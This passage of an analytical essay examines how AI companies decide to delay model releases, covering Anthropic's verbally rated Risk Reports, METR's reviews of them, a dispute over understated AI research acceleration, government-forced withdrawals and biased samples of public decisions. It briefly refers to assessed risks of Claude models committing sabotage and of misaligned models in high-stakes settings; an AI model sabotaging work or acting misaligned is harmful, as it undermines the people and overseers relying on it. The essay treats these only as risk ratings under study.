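Anthropic said its Risk Reports would quantify risk, but their main ratings are in words. In an earlier report, from 2025, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by two Claude models "very low but not negligible". METR, which independently evaluates AI models, repeats this wording in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and explains that Anthropic meant the models posed no significant risk of actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

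Anthropic raised its risk ratings in August 2026, though none went above "low", according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also judged its protection against known chemical and biological weapons to be weaker than it had thought, after finding a gap in its filters that it had overlooked for 11 months.

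Terms such as "very low" and "low" are too vague to test the fourfold pattern. If a possible loss is 1,000 times the loss from delaying, the typical person delays if "very low" means 0.1% but releases if it means 0.001%. Either choice would fit the report, so an outsider could call the same executive reckless or too cautious depending on the number they assumed. A change from "very low" to "low" is also unclear, because the risk might have doubled or grown a hundredfold.

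The words would matter less if outsiders could check the evidence behind them. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about AI that automates research. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic may have been right for reasons it left out of the report, but readers couldn't have known that.

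The August report led to a more serious disagreement. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The company's policy counts a model as highly capable, and applies stricter rules, once the model could double the rate of AI progress. In November 2026, METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration.

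An error in that direction suits a company that wants to avoid stricter rules, but it could also be an honest mistake about something that is hard to measure and was changing quickly. Anthropic had already admitted in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming difficult and needed more subjective judgment than it would like. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming information it didn't have to disclose, which would be unusual for a company trying to hide its risks.

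If executives relied on an estimate that was too low, their decisions would look bolder than they intended. The effect could be large near a threshold. Someone who estimates the speed-up at 1.9 times continues under the ordinary rules, while someone who estimates it at 2.1 times may have to delay, even though their estimates differ by only about 10% and they may feel the same about risk.

### Delays imposed by government

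The US government, rather than the companies, caused some of the most visible interruptions of 2026. Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis adds that the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, while OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

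The 20-day delay is not evidence of whether Anthropic's executives would have accepted one voluntarily. OpenAI's case is less clear. A company can refuse a request, but refusing may be unwise when the government has just forced a rival to withdraw its models.

A forced withdrawal could still help measure how much a company loses by delaying, because the company didn't pick a convenient time for it. If most customers stayed with Anthropic, its executives may now see a few weeks' delay as a smaller loss than they had feared. The threat of further intervention could also encourage delays that look voluntary, since a company may prefer to pause on its own terms rather than be forced to.

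The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is voluntary. Amodei points out that it encourages companies to admit independent evaluators, as Anthropic had already agreed to do. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Every signatory has to pay for these measures, so they put none of the six at a large disadvantage, and signing is weak evidence of how long a company would delay a model on its own. If a company later holds back a release after an auditor's warning, outsiders will also have to ask whether it would have done so without the auditor.

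### Missing cases and missing numbers

Eight decisions at two companies are far too few for a statistical test. They are also not a fair sample, because the companies announced all the delays, while journalists and employees revealed the decisions to press on. Suppose that developers face 40 such choices, delaying in 20 and pressing on in 20. If they announce eight of the delays and employees leak two of the decisions to press on, the public will see four times as many delays, although the two were equally common.

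Many delays may never become public. A company has little reason to announce that it spent an extra month fixing a model, especially if it never announced a launch date. Anthropic described its April freeze in detail at the end of August, when it needed to reassure people after the accidents. Leaks have a different bias, because employees are more likely to talk when they are angry or when something has gone wrong. The two emails to OpenAI's executives might never have reached a newspaper if the tests had ended without incident.

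The most important missing information is what executives believed before they decided. Amodei wants independent evaluators to have nearly the same access as employees, so the evaluators could ask executives to write down, before each decision, the probability of a catastrophe, how much a delay would reduce it, and what the company would lose by delaying. The company could keep the answers secret for a year or two to protect its plans. Executives might still skew their answers if they expected people to read them later, but written estimates are harder to adjust afterwards than memories.

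Only some of these decisions would help to test the fourfold pattern. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the typical person and a risk-neutral one make different choices only if the possible loss is between 39 and 100 times the cost of delay. At 0.1%, the range is 228 to 1,000 times. Both delay if the loss is above the range and release if it is below. The loss will usually be far above the range for an executive who thinks about human extinction, and far below it for one who thinks about refunds and bad publicity.
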